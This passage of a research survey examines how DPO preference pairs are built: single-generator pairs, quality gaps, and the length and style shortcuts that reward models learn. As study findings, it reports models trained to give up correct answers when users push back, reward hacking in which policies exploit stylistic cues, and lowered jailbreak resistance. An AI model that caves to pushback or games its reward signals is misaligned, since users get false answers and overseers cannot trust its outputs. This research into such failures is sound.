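Lee and colleagues extended this work to models that write long solutions to math problems. They trained Nemotron-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 16,500 problems. A weak model, s1-3B, wrote every rejected solution. In each dataset, a single stronger model wrote all the chosen solutions. The six stronger models were s1 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Nemotron at 4, 8 and 49 billion.

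Using stronger models to write the chosen answers barely improved results on mathematics, the subject of the training data, but steadily improved results on science questions and programming, which the training data did not cover. It also widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. When a judge rated whether each step follows from the last on a 5-point scale, the gap grew from 0.96 points with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. Lee and colleagues argue that the wider gap explains the gains in other subjects.

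That explanation is plausible, but changing the generator also changes the style of every chosen answer, more than selecting wide-gap pairs within one dataset does. Lee and colleagues describe no length control in their main experiments. Still, a shortcut limited to the style of mathematics solutions would be unlikely to help with programming, so the policy probably learned something useful as well.

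In another experiment, Lee and colleagues took all the solutions from one generator, Nemotron-4B, and varied whether the chosen and rejected ones had the right final answer. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. It improved even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Some of the gain may also come from DPO training itself, regardless of which solution is preferred. A run with random labels would help separate the two explanations.

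### Olmo 3's preference data

Developers have already trained a full-scale model partly on pairs in which one model wrote every chosen answer and another wrote every rejected one. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes preference training as contrastive learning on "high-contrast" pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) break down the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chatbot. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser from the answers of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs were conversations with several turns.

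*Olmo 3* reports that the two main kinds of pair complemented each other. Chosen answers tended to be longer in the unfiltered data, so the developers applied a length control. According to the paper, this lowered scores immediately after DPO but led to a better model after the reinforcement learning that followed.

Blank and colleagues found that training on the single-generator pairs also made models more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, then pushed back with messages such as "Are you sure?" The rate of switching to a wrong answer, which they call sycophantic agreement, was 12% before DPO and 32% after DPO on the full dataset. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone gave 35%, while training on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

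Qwen3-32B gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When the researchers swapped the labels, making the smaller model's answers the chosen ones, the trained model's rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the choice of which model's answers to prefer must have caused the difference.

Blank and colleagues explain this with DPO's own mathematics. If one generator writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the score that best explains the labels is

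score = log (probability under the chosen generator / probability under the rejected generator)

Anything the chosen generator does more often than the rejected one therefore gets a higher score. Across 15 pairs of generators, the log ratio of their rates of sycophantic agreement accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

The training pairs contained almost no examples of the habit. Only 11 conversations had a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. Chosen answers were slightly less likely than rejected ones to agree with the user's stated view (5.9% versus 6.4%). Filtering out the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the rate.

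This shows that a policy can pick up a generator's habits from differences too subtle to see in any one pair. That may help explain why matching length, format and relevance did not solve Wang and colleagues' problem. Giving in to pushback is not a shortcut in the usual sense, though, because it hardly ever appears in the pairs and so can't separate the two answers.

### When single-generator pairs fall short

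Curci and colleagues compared labelling answers by the size of the model that wrote them with using judged data, and their result was much less favourable to labelling by size than that of Geng and colleagues. They started with the preference data for OLMo2-1B, a small open model, in which a language model had judged answers from many generators. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of a single larger model and a single smaller one from the same family. They did this with five pairs of generators and trained several models on the resulting datasets.

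The table shows the change in average test score, in percentage points. The last column comes from a further experiment with nine generators and no judge.

| Trained model | Original judged data | One pair of generators (average of five) | Nine generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
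| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The result for OLMo2-1B matters most because the original prompts were designed for that model. None of the five pairs raised OLMo2-1B's average score by more than 0.67 points.

Curci and colleagues then looked for surface differences. Always picking the longer answer would be right for about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55% of the original data. For the two sets of OLMo 2 pairs, it would be right for only 48% and 44%.

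But length does not explain the poor results. The two sets of OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length cue, yet they lowered OLMo2-1B's average score by 0.44 and 0.88 points, while the two sets of Qwen3 pairs raised it slightly. Of these four sets, one of the OLMo 2 sets helped the other four models in the table most, but their average gain was still less than 1 point, compared with 2.5 points from the original data.

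The researchers therefore tested style separately from length, by recording 11 features of answers to grade-school mathematics problems, such as bold type, numbered lists and a box around the final answer. A simple classifier given only these features reached an AUROC of 83% on one set of OLMo 2 pairs and 100% on another set, which the researchers picked as an extreme case. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so guessing would give 50%.

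This confirms that style alone can distinguish two generators, as Curci and colleagues' formula predicts. But it covers only one subject and two sets of pairs, and it doesn't show that the trained policies used those features.

In the training records, policies trained on single-generator pairs ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one much more often than policies trained on the original data, a difference of about 27%, but improved less on the tests. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, assuming that the quality difference between chosen and rejected answers was the same in both datasets. But they had replaced the answers, so that difference may have changed. A fixed rule also gives more consistent labels than a judge, which would make the pairs easier to learn even without a stylistic shortcut.

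### A partial gain from more generators

If the problem comes from traits specific to two generators, adding more generators should weaken it. Curci and colleagues ranked nine models by their test results, split them into high, middle and low groups, and took the two answers in each pair from different groups. They always labeled the answer from the higher group as preferred, so there was still no judge comparing the answers themselves.

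This improved the average score of three of the four models they trained. For Qwen2-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, it closed between a third and two-fifths of the gap between single-generator pairs and the original data. For Qwen1.5-4B it closed about a sixth, and Mistral-7B's score fell slightly. Most of the benefit was on a test of following precise instructions. Qwen1.5-4B, which had gained nothing on average from single-generator pairs, gained 9.11 points on that test.

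The experiment may understate what diversity can do. The three models in the high group wrote only chosen answers, the three in the low group wrote only rejected ones, and only the three middle models wrote both. A policy could therefore still do well by learning what the strong models' styles had in common.

Some of the gains credited to diversity may instead have come from better answers, since six of the nine generators had not been in the single-pair experiments. When Curci and colleagues mixed only the original generators, the average improved by less for Qwen2-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, and did not improve for Qwen1.5-4B.

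The experiments did not change the style of the answers directly. The researchers argue that this would be impractical in a large dataset, where the relevant features differ between subjects and nobody can list them in advance. The experiments therefore link single-generator pairs to both stylistic cues and weak results, but do not show that the cues caused the weak results.

### Why the results disagree

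The choice of task explains some of the conflict. Geng and colleagues also measured safety. Training on their best dataset improved the model's general abilities but lowered its average resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards, from 90.1 to 74.7. They point out that Qwen 2.5 3B, the better generator overall, is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

That can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 3.2 1B, and pairs from those two still lowered resistance to 82.0. Tülu 3's judged data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts may be part of the cause. After training on Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the model still refused about 96% of openly unsafe requests. Wang and colleagues tested requests of this kind and found frequent failures. Those failures therefore seem more likely to come from Wang and colleagues'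 practice of always rejecting the model's own answers than from the subject of safety alone.

The loss function can't explain why Geng and colleagues disagree with Curci and colleagues, since both used length-normalised DPO. Wang and colleagues used ordinary DPO, which may have contributed to their results. But Blank and colleagues found that six other preference losses passed on at least as much sycophantic agreement as DPO, so changing the loss does not reliably stop a policy from learning a generator's habits.

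Differences in length control don't explain the conflicting results either. Geng and colleagues got good results without matching the lengths of the answers, while Curci and colleagues got poor results from OLMo 2 pairs that were already close in length.

The comparison baseline doesn't explain the disagreement either, since both groups compared single-generator pairs with judged data from many generators. They also used closely related models. Geng and colleagues found that OLMo-2-7B's average rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with their pairs and to 54.8 with the judged data. Curci and colleagues tested the 1B version and found that the judged data did better by almost 5 points.

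The remaining differences are in the choice of models. Curci and colleagues trained mostly smaller models and never tried Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair that worked best for Geng and colleagues. Some of their generators were also far stronger than the model being trained. For example, Gemma 2 27B and 9B wrote the answers for OLMo2-1B. Geng and colleagues had seen harm in a similar setup, with both generators much stronger than the model being trained.

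Training settings may also matter. Geng and colleagues tried several dataset sizes and, for their best setup, reported the best of five random seeds, following Tülu 3's practice. Curci and colleagues trained for a fixed 1,000 steps. They found that learning rates suited to the original data often damaged models trained on single-generator pairs, so they added much lower rates to their search. Lower rates limit the damage but also change the model less.

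A direct test would be to take one of Curci and colleagues' datasets and rewrite both answers in each pair in the same format, keeping their content and labels. Grade-school mathematics would be a practical starting point because the 11 stylistic features are already known. If the rewritten pairs worked as well as judged data, style would be the likely cause. If they still fell short, the cause would have to be the content of the answers, the labels or some subtler trace of the generators.

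## Experiments that select preference pairs by the size of the quality gap

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 start from existing preference datasets and vary which answers they pair or which pairs they keep. Every condition draws on the same pool of answers, so these experiments come closer to isolating the quality gap than experiments that change the generators, which alter the answers' quality, length and style together. The studies disagree about whether small gaps help, partly because they measure the gap differently.

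### Three measures of the gap

The simplest measure of the quality gap is the difference between the two answers' ratings. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratings that language models gave the answers in UltraFeedback. One prompt asks how many chloroplasts hyenas have. The chosen answer, rated 10, explains that animals have none, and the rejected answer, rated 2, says hyenas have around 100. Few gaps are this large, and about half are below 1 point.

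Another measure of the quality gap is a reward model's margin, its score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) use this margin in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 1.3 means the chosen answer should win 79% of the time, and 3.5 means 97%. If the reward model has a length bias, the margin partly measures the difference in length between the two answers.

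The third measure uses a policy that has already been through DPO. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, compare it with its reference copy:

gap = β log [ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β log [ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ]

Here π is the probability the trained policy gives an answer, π_ref is the probability the reference copy gives it, and β sets the scale. If DPO doubled the chosen answer's probability and halved the rejected one's, the gap would be β log 4, or about 0.14 when β is 0.1. The gap is negative if the policy favours the rejected answer relative to the reference.

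Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, rank pairs by their DPO loss under a policy not trained on them. That loss is −log σ(gap), so a high loss means a small or negative implicit gap.

The implicit gap depends on the policy's ability as much as on the answers. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the prompt asks for the sum of an 8-digit and a 15-digit number. The chosen answer is right and the rejected one is wrong, so the quality gap is large, but the pair was fairly hard for a 7-billion-parameter policy. When Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult by their loss, the differences between GPT-4's ratings of the two answers overlapped heavily across the groups. Selecting pairs by implicit gap is therefore a poor substitute for selecting them by quality gap.

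### Training on the smallest implicit gaps

Qi and colleagues kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit gaps from each of four datasets: SHP (385,000 pairs labelled by people), Skywork (77,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000). They computed the gaps using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and its reference copy. They then trained a separate reward model, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and tested it on RewardBench.

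They compared their selection with the full dataset, a random 10%, and three other ways of picking 10%. ZIP favours text that is hard to compress, DiverseEvol favours examples unlike those already picked, and Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO favours pairs with large gaps. The table shows overall accuracy.

| Training pairs | SHP | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
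| Smallest gaps | 70.6% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 75.2% |
| Random | 68.8% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| ZIP | 70.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 76.1% |
| DiverseEvol | 69.5% | 73.6% | 70.6% | 74.9% |
| Selective DPO | 69.2% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 75.2% |

Small-gap pairs beat random ones on every dataset, by 1.3 to 4 points, but beat the full dataset only on SHP.

The overall scores combine gains in one RewardBench category with losses in another. On Chat-Hard, which consists of trick questions and subtly different answers, models trained on the small-gap pairs scored 3 to 9 points higher than models trained on the full dataset for three of the four datasets, and almost tied with them for RLHFlow. On reasoning they did worse for all four, most of all for Skywork, where accuracy was 61.4% compared with 83.5%. The Chat-Hard result would be expected if the other pairs taught superficial cues, but the selection may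 also have changed the mix of subjects, which could explain both results.

Narrowing the selection to the 5% of SHP pairs with the smallest gaps lowered accuracy to 62.8%. A shortage of data is probably not the main reason, since that 5% is still about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the Skywork selection. A more likely reason is that Qi and colleagues rank gaps by their signed value, so the pairs whose labels conflict most with the policy come first, and some of those labels are probably wrong.

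The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO on the same selections. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a policy's answers with a baseline model's. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers, was about 1 point higher with small-gap pairs than with random ones.

### Discarding the hardest half

Gao and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They split a dataset in half, trained a policy on each half with DPO, and used each policy to compute the loss on the half it wasn't trained on. They did this three times and averaged the losses for each pair. Selective DPO then trains a new policy on the 50% of pairs with the lowest average loss, starting with the easiest.

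On UltraFeedback, training only on the easy pairs, in sorted order, raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B, compared with DPO on all pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

Pang and colleagues later tested Selective DPO with a different judge model and got weaker results. For Llama-3-8B, the raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. For Mistral-7B, the length-controlled rate fell from 5.1% to 3.9%. A policy that had mainly learned to write longer answers would show a large raw gain and no length-controlled gain. Gao and colleagues themselves list the tendency to write longer answers as a limitation, and suggest that a bias in the data causes it.

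Both methods rank pairs by the same quantity but keep opposite ends of the ranking, so it is odd that both reportedly produced gains. Differences in how many pairs were kept and which policies ranked them may explain this. Qi and colleagues gave Selective DPO only 10% of the pairs, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few easy pairs also hurts. Gao and colleagues' policies had trained on the other half of the same dataset, so a high loss meant that a pair went against the patterns in that dataset. Qi and colleagues' policy had already gone through preference training elsewhere.

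A reward model that has learned a shortcut can have a high loss on a pair either because the pair contradicts the shortcut or because its label is wrong. In the earlier two-input example, the length-biased reward model has a loss of 0.91 on the pair whose better answer is shorter, compared with 0.018 on the pairs it trained on. Selective DPO would discard this pair, even though it is the kind that corrects a length bias, while Qi and colleagues' method would select it. Neither method can distinguish it from a mislabeled pair with the same loss.

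### Capacity or bad labels

Gao and colleagues argue that most of the hard pairs are correctly labelled but exceed the policy's capacity. To test this, they trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on about 7,000 pairs, adding them in order from easy to hard. Performance peaked after about 64% of the pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. Moderately difficult pairs often involved arithmetic or translation between languages such as Japanese and Filipino, which a small model may not be able to judge.

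Leaving out such pairs hurt performance on grade-school mathematics problems, where Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

The evidence against bad labels as the cause is weaker. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still fell when training reached them. So the original labels can't nearly all have been wrong, but many could have been. If a quarter had been wrong, reversing every label would have made three quarters wrong. When the researchers reversed only the labels that a reward model disputed, the length-controlled win rate rose by less than 1 point. Yet they describe the very hardest pairs as likely to be mislabelled.

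### Noisy labels and false negatives

Small quality gaps make labels less reliable even when raters are careful. If people prefer the better of two answers 55% of the time, 45% of the labels favour the worse one. When a reward model starts by scoring both answers equally, every label has a gradient factor of 0.5, so the average push towards the better answer is 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.05. If 98% of people prefer the better answer, the average is 0.48. Small-gap pairs can therefore produce large updates that mostly cancel out, so a large gradient alone does not make a pair informative.

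Pang and colleagues found UltraFeedback pairs in which one answer is marked as chosen and the other as rejected, even though neither is rated higher. In one pair, the answers are the same sentence except for "into" in one and "to" in the other, and both are rated 8. In another, the user asks "How have you been?" The chosen answer explains that an AI has no feelings, while the rejected one says it is doing well and asks the user the same question. Both are rated 7.

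Training on 2,000 such ties with DPO slightly lowered Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate and slightly raised Mistral-7B's. Ties can reduce a length bias only if their labels are random. A judge with a length bias would tend to choose the longer of two equally good answers, so small-gap pairs could also teach the shortcut.

The counterpart in contrastive learning is the false negative, an item that training treats as non-matching but that actually matches. If the developer wants an encoder to group photographs by subject, one photograph of a dog is a false negative for another. With ten equally common classes, about a tenth of randomly drawn negatives are false negatives.

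Looking for hard negatives makes the problem worse, because false negatives tend to be the most similar to the anchor. Suppose 10% of the negatives are false, and their similarity scores are all 2 higher than those of the true negatives. Weighting negatives by exp(β × similarity) then raises the false negatives' share of the total weight from 10% to 45% when β is 1, and to 86% when β is 2.

Researchers used class labels to correct for this in the image experiments, but that is harder to do with preference data. Class labels can be used to tell whether two photographs both show dogs, but there is no correct preference between two equally good answers. More ratings can show that a pair is a tie, and the developer then has to decide what to do with it.

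### Fine-tuning on small-gap pairs

Pang and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three gap levels. As the gap shrank, results got steadily worse and the model learned more slowly to rank the training pairs. They propose keeping the small-gap pairs but training on them without comparing the two responses.

They suspect likelihood displacement is part of the reason. DPO's loss depends only on how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. If the log-probability of the chosen answer drops by 2 and that of the rejected answer drops by 5, the chosen answer still gains 3 relative to the rejected one. Pang and colleagues argue that this is a particular risk when the two answers are nearly identical.

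The MixDPO method first applies DPO to pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, going from the widest gap to the narrowest. It then applies supervised fine-tuning to the chosen answers from the remaining 7,387 pairs, so training no longer pushes down the rejected answer, which may be just as good. The table compares MixDPO with ordinary DPO.

| Test | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, MixDPO |
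|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 9.4% | 14.4% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 16.8% | 36.7% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 20.4% | 16.6% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.94 | 6.17 | 5.14 | 5.55 |

Scores improved on most of these tests, but the gains look fragile. Llama-3-8B did worse on Arena-Hard, and its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose four times as much as its length-controlled one. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduced the length-controlled rate to 6.5%, below that of ordinary DPO. When the researchers swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, so that DPO used the first group and fine-tuning used the second, the length-controlled rate fell to 8.7%. The smallest gaps may need separate treatment, or the 14.4% result may have been partly luck.

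### A wider gap or a better chosen answer

The quality gap in a pair can widen because the chosen answer is better or because the rejected one is worse. To separate these two effects, Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on different pairings of those answers. The table shows the results for about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts. Before DPO, the policy's length-controlled win rate was 12.7%.

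| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5% |
| Best | Third | 34.2% |
| Best | Second | 33.6% |
| Second | Worst | 30.9% |
| Third | Worst | 26.7% |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8% |

Making the chosen answer better added 10.7 points when the rejected answer was always the worst one, while making the rejected answer worse added 2.9 points when the chosen answer was always the best one.

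A second experiment changed only the rejected answers. Widening the average margin from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points. In a set with slightly worse chosen answers, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8 points. Improving the chosen answers at a roughly constant margin added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

This finding makes the other studies harder to interpret. Pang and colleagues' wide-gap pairs probably had better chosen answers as well as worse rejected ones, so the gap itself may not have caused the improvement. The finding also casts doubt on the idea that wide gaps are harmful, since a wider gap never lowered the win rate in these comparisons.

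However, the comparison may not have contributed much. When Pan and colleagues simply fine-tuned the policy on the best answers, the win rate was 35.8%, almost as high as the best result with DPO. The chosen answers were much better than the policy's own, so it could improve by imitating them. The earlier experiments with weak generators are a harder test of what a policy learns from the gap, because in those experiments imitation made a policy worse and comparison made it better.

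### Length and style at different gap sizes

The four studies tested which pairs are useful for training, but none checked whether models trained on wide-gap pairs rely more on shortcuts such as length or style. A policy with a length bias could still earn a high win rate, especially if the judge has the same bias.

Two of the studies measured length. In the Skywork data, Qi and colleagues found that chosen answers averaged 2,057 tokens and rejected ones 2,337, a difference of 280. In the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit gaps, the averages were 2,198 and 2,506, a difference of 308. Selecting hard pairs therefore did not make the two kinds of answer closer in average length. The selected answers were longer, but length can't explain the whole gain, because training on the longest 10% of pairs gave an accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 75.9% for the pairs with the smallest gaps.

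Gao and colleagues report that the length difference between chosen and rejected answers does not vary significantly across their easy, medium and difficult groups. They base this on the overlap between the distributions, which could hide a small but consistent difference.

These measurements suggest that hard pairs can still contain length cues. But both studies sorted pairs by implicit gap or loss, so it remains unknown whether length differences grow with the quality gap as rated by a judge. Pan et al. and Pang et al. did use ratings or a reward model, but they don't report how response length varies with gap size.

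No study measured style, though Gao and colleagues' examples suggest that it matters. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected answer is gushing and full of giggles and bounces, while the chosen answer is plain. In two of the three hardest, the chosen answer is chatty and the rejected answer is short and to the point. The first group would be easy and the second hard for a policy that had learned to avoid chattiness, regardless of what it had learned about the questions. Avoiding chattiness mostly favours the better answer in these examples, so discarding the exceptions does little harm. If the policy had learned a bad rule, the same filter would also remove correctly labelled exceptions to it.

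## Tests of what trained reward models have learned

Researchers have to test a reward model after training to find out which features it relies on. Some compare its choices on training pairs with its choices on new pairs, while others change an answer's style and try to keep the content the same.

### Counterfactual memorization

Verhoeven and colleagues measure how much a reward model's ranking of a pair depends on having trained on that pair. They train the same model many times on different subsets of a dataset. For each pair, they average the probability the model gives the chosen answer, first over the runs that included the pair and then over the runs that left it out. The difference between the two averages is the pair's counterfactual memorization.

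The numbers in this example are invented:

| Preference pair | Probability when in training | Probability when left out | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen answer is longer and more detailed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The chosen answer is a single word and the rejected one is long | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| The two answers are almost the same | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The model ranks the first pair correctly with or without training on it, because it has learned a rule from other pairs that works here. The second pair breaks that rule, so the model ranks it correctly only after training on it. The first and third pairs have the same low memorization for opposite reasons, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analyse the two probabilities separately.

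The tests used two datasets in which people chatted with language models and judged the answers. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users, who scored each answer from 1 to 100. The first answers in a conversation came from a pool of 21 models, and the winning model wrote all the later ones. COMMUNITY has 137,000 pairs. Its users picked the best of four answers, all written by the same Llama model.

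For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on each of 25 subsets. They left each pair out of five subsets. They left out all of a user's pairs together, so no model could learn that user's tastes from some pairs and apply them to the rest.

They then described each pair by the differences between its two answers, such as length, emotion and whether one refused the request, and added information about the user and the generator. They trained a small network to predict the probabilities from these features. The table shows the average size of each feature's contribution to the predictions.

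| Feature | PRISM, in training | PRISM, left out | COMMUNITY, in training | COMMUNITY, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gap | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Generator | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

### Wide gaps and the training loss

The reward model was better at ranking the PRISM pairs it had trained on when the quality gap was wider. The gap made little difference for pairs left out of training, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation of memory, because they would like a reward model to get obvious comparisons right without having seen them and to memorize the subtle or controversial ones.

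The result shows that a pair with a large quality gap isn't necessarily easy for the model. However, the PRISM result may partly come from the loss function. The researchers added a term based on the difference between the user's two scores, following the developers of Llama 2, who had found that such a term improved accuracy on clearly different answers and lowered it on similar ones.

The pattern was similar with the COMMUNITY loss, which had no such term, so the term is probably not the whole explanation. But the COMMUNITY data are weaker evidence about the quality gap, because users only picked a favourite. Verhoeven and colleagues had to estimate the gap from how different users chose among answers to the same prompt, and users started from a prompt supplied by the dataset's creators only about 2% of the time.

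The quality gap by itself predicted 36% of the variation in PRISM's training probabilities and 30% of the variation in its left-out probabilities, so the large contrast between the two appears only when the analysis includes the other features. Perhaps wide-gap pairs also tend to differ in generator and length, and the model uses those differences to rank new pairs. That would support the worry about easy pairs, but the researchers did not test it. Length and complexity by themselves predicted almost none of the variation, which is hard to reconcile with their large contribution in the full analysis.

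### Recognising the generator

In PRISM, the feature that most influenced memorization was which model, or generator, had written each answer. The reward model wasn't given the generators' names, so it must have picked up on something in their answers. Its ranking of the 21 generators closely matched the users' ranking, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. When an answer from an unpopular generator won, the reward model did much worse on the pair if it hadn't been trained on that pair.

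Unlike the experiments with one strong and one weak generator, PRISM had many generators, and people judged every answer. The cue survived because some generators won much more often than others. Drawing from a pool of generators does not remove a shortcut in this case, according to Curci and colleagues' formula.

Recognising which model wrote an answer gives a reward model some evidence of the answer's quality, because a model that usually writes better answers has probably written a better one this time. This recognition becomes a shortcut when the reward model gives more weight to that model's usual quality than to the answer itself.

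COMMUNITY could not contain this cue because one model wrote all the responses, but the reward model was sensitive to a different feature of the dataset. It did much worse on new pairs from users with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in their English or the topics they discussed. The main difference was that nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment.

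### Length as a default rule

Length and complexity mattered more for new pairs than for training pairs in both datasets. The reward model tended to rank a new pair correctly when the chosen answer was longer or more complex than the rejected one, and it had to memorize many of the pairs where the chosen answer was neither. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs usually had short chosen answers, some only one word long.

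Refusals followed a similar pattern. The reward model did well on new pairs when the chosen answer complied with the request, but when the chosen answer was a refusal, it tended to do well only on pairs it had been trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the model memorizes exceptions but keeps the general rule and applies it to new answers.

This evidence is correlational. Longer answers differ from shorter ones in many ways, and nobody edited the answers to isolate the effect of length. The features together explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and about a third in COMMUNITY. Each pair was absent from only five runs, so the estimates for individual pairs are noisy.

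The models were also small, and training adjusted only about 2% of their parameters. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave very similar results, but this is only weak evidence about much larger ones. The researchers deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although after the first pass accuracy on new pairs fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. The results may therefore overstate how much an ordinary reward model memorizes.

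### Rewriting an answer to change one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gets closer to measuring cause and effect by editing the answers. GPT-4o rewrites an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, then rewrites the result to reduce that feature. The reward model compares both rewrites, so any general effect of GPT-4o's rewriting should apply to each.

The study covers length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged every pair. The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, and three general language models acting as judges.

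Models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases overall, and disagreed with the majority of the human judges in about 40%. But the results varied widely by feature:

- **Length:** The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time.
- **Jargon:** The reward models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.
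- **Lists:** The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked it about as much.
- **Agreement with the user:** The reward models preferred the more agreeable version less often than people did. The general language models preferred it 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

A reward model's strong preference for a feature doesn't by itself show a shortcut, because people may share that preference. Length and jargon are clearer cases of shortcuts. With 100 questions per feature, each percentage could easily be off by about 10 points, but the differences between the reward models and people are larger than that.

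The researchers also correlated the change in each feature with which answer won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for a strong reward model's, so the reward model tended to choose answers where the features were stronger, and people were slightly less likely to choose them.

To look for the source, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair was a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The researchers suggest that reward models turn these mild imbalances into much stronger preferences, as Singhal and colleagues reported for length.

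The jargon figures also have a simpler possible explanation. The reward models' 47.5% is closer to the 54.4% in the training data than to the 20.9% among the people in the study. The models may have learned the preferences in their training labels fairly accurately, and the people in the study may have had different tastes or disliked the exaggerated jargon that GPT-4o added.

The edits don't always isolate one feature either. In the study's example, the short answer says that exercise is good for the heart, muscles and stress. The longer version adds jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day as examples and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, so a reward model could prefer it for the added detail rather than its length. Pairs like these can also be used as training data to correct a bias.

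### How RM-Bench separates style from substance

In *RM-Bench*, Liu and colleagues compare right and wrong answers as well as different styles. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the right and wrong answers, so the generator's habits reveal little about which is which. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers to the safety questions. For general questions, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and programming, they sampled several solutions and used known answers or automatic tests to pick a right one and a wrong one.

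Suppose a reward model scores each answer by adding a bonus for length and formatting to a score for content. In RM-Bench, the bonus helps the right answer in Easy comparisons, cancels out in Normal ones, where the styles match, and helps the wrong answer in Hard ones. The difference between Easy and Hard accuracy therefore shows how much the model relies on style.

Liu and colleagues give an example with one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave the correct sentence 4.48 points and the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. The correct term was worth 0.01 points and the extra clause 0.19, so the model scored the wrong answer higher once it was longer.

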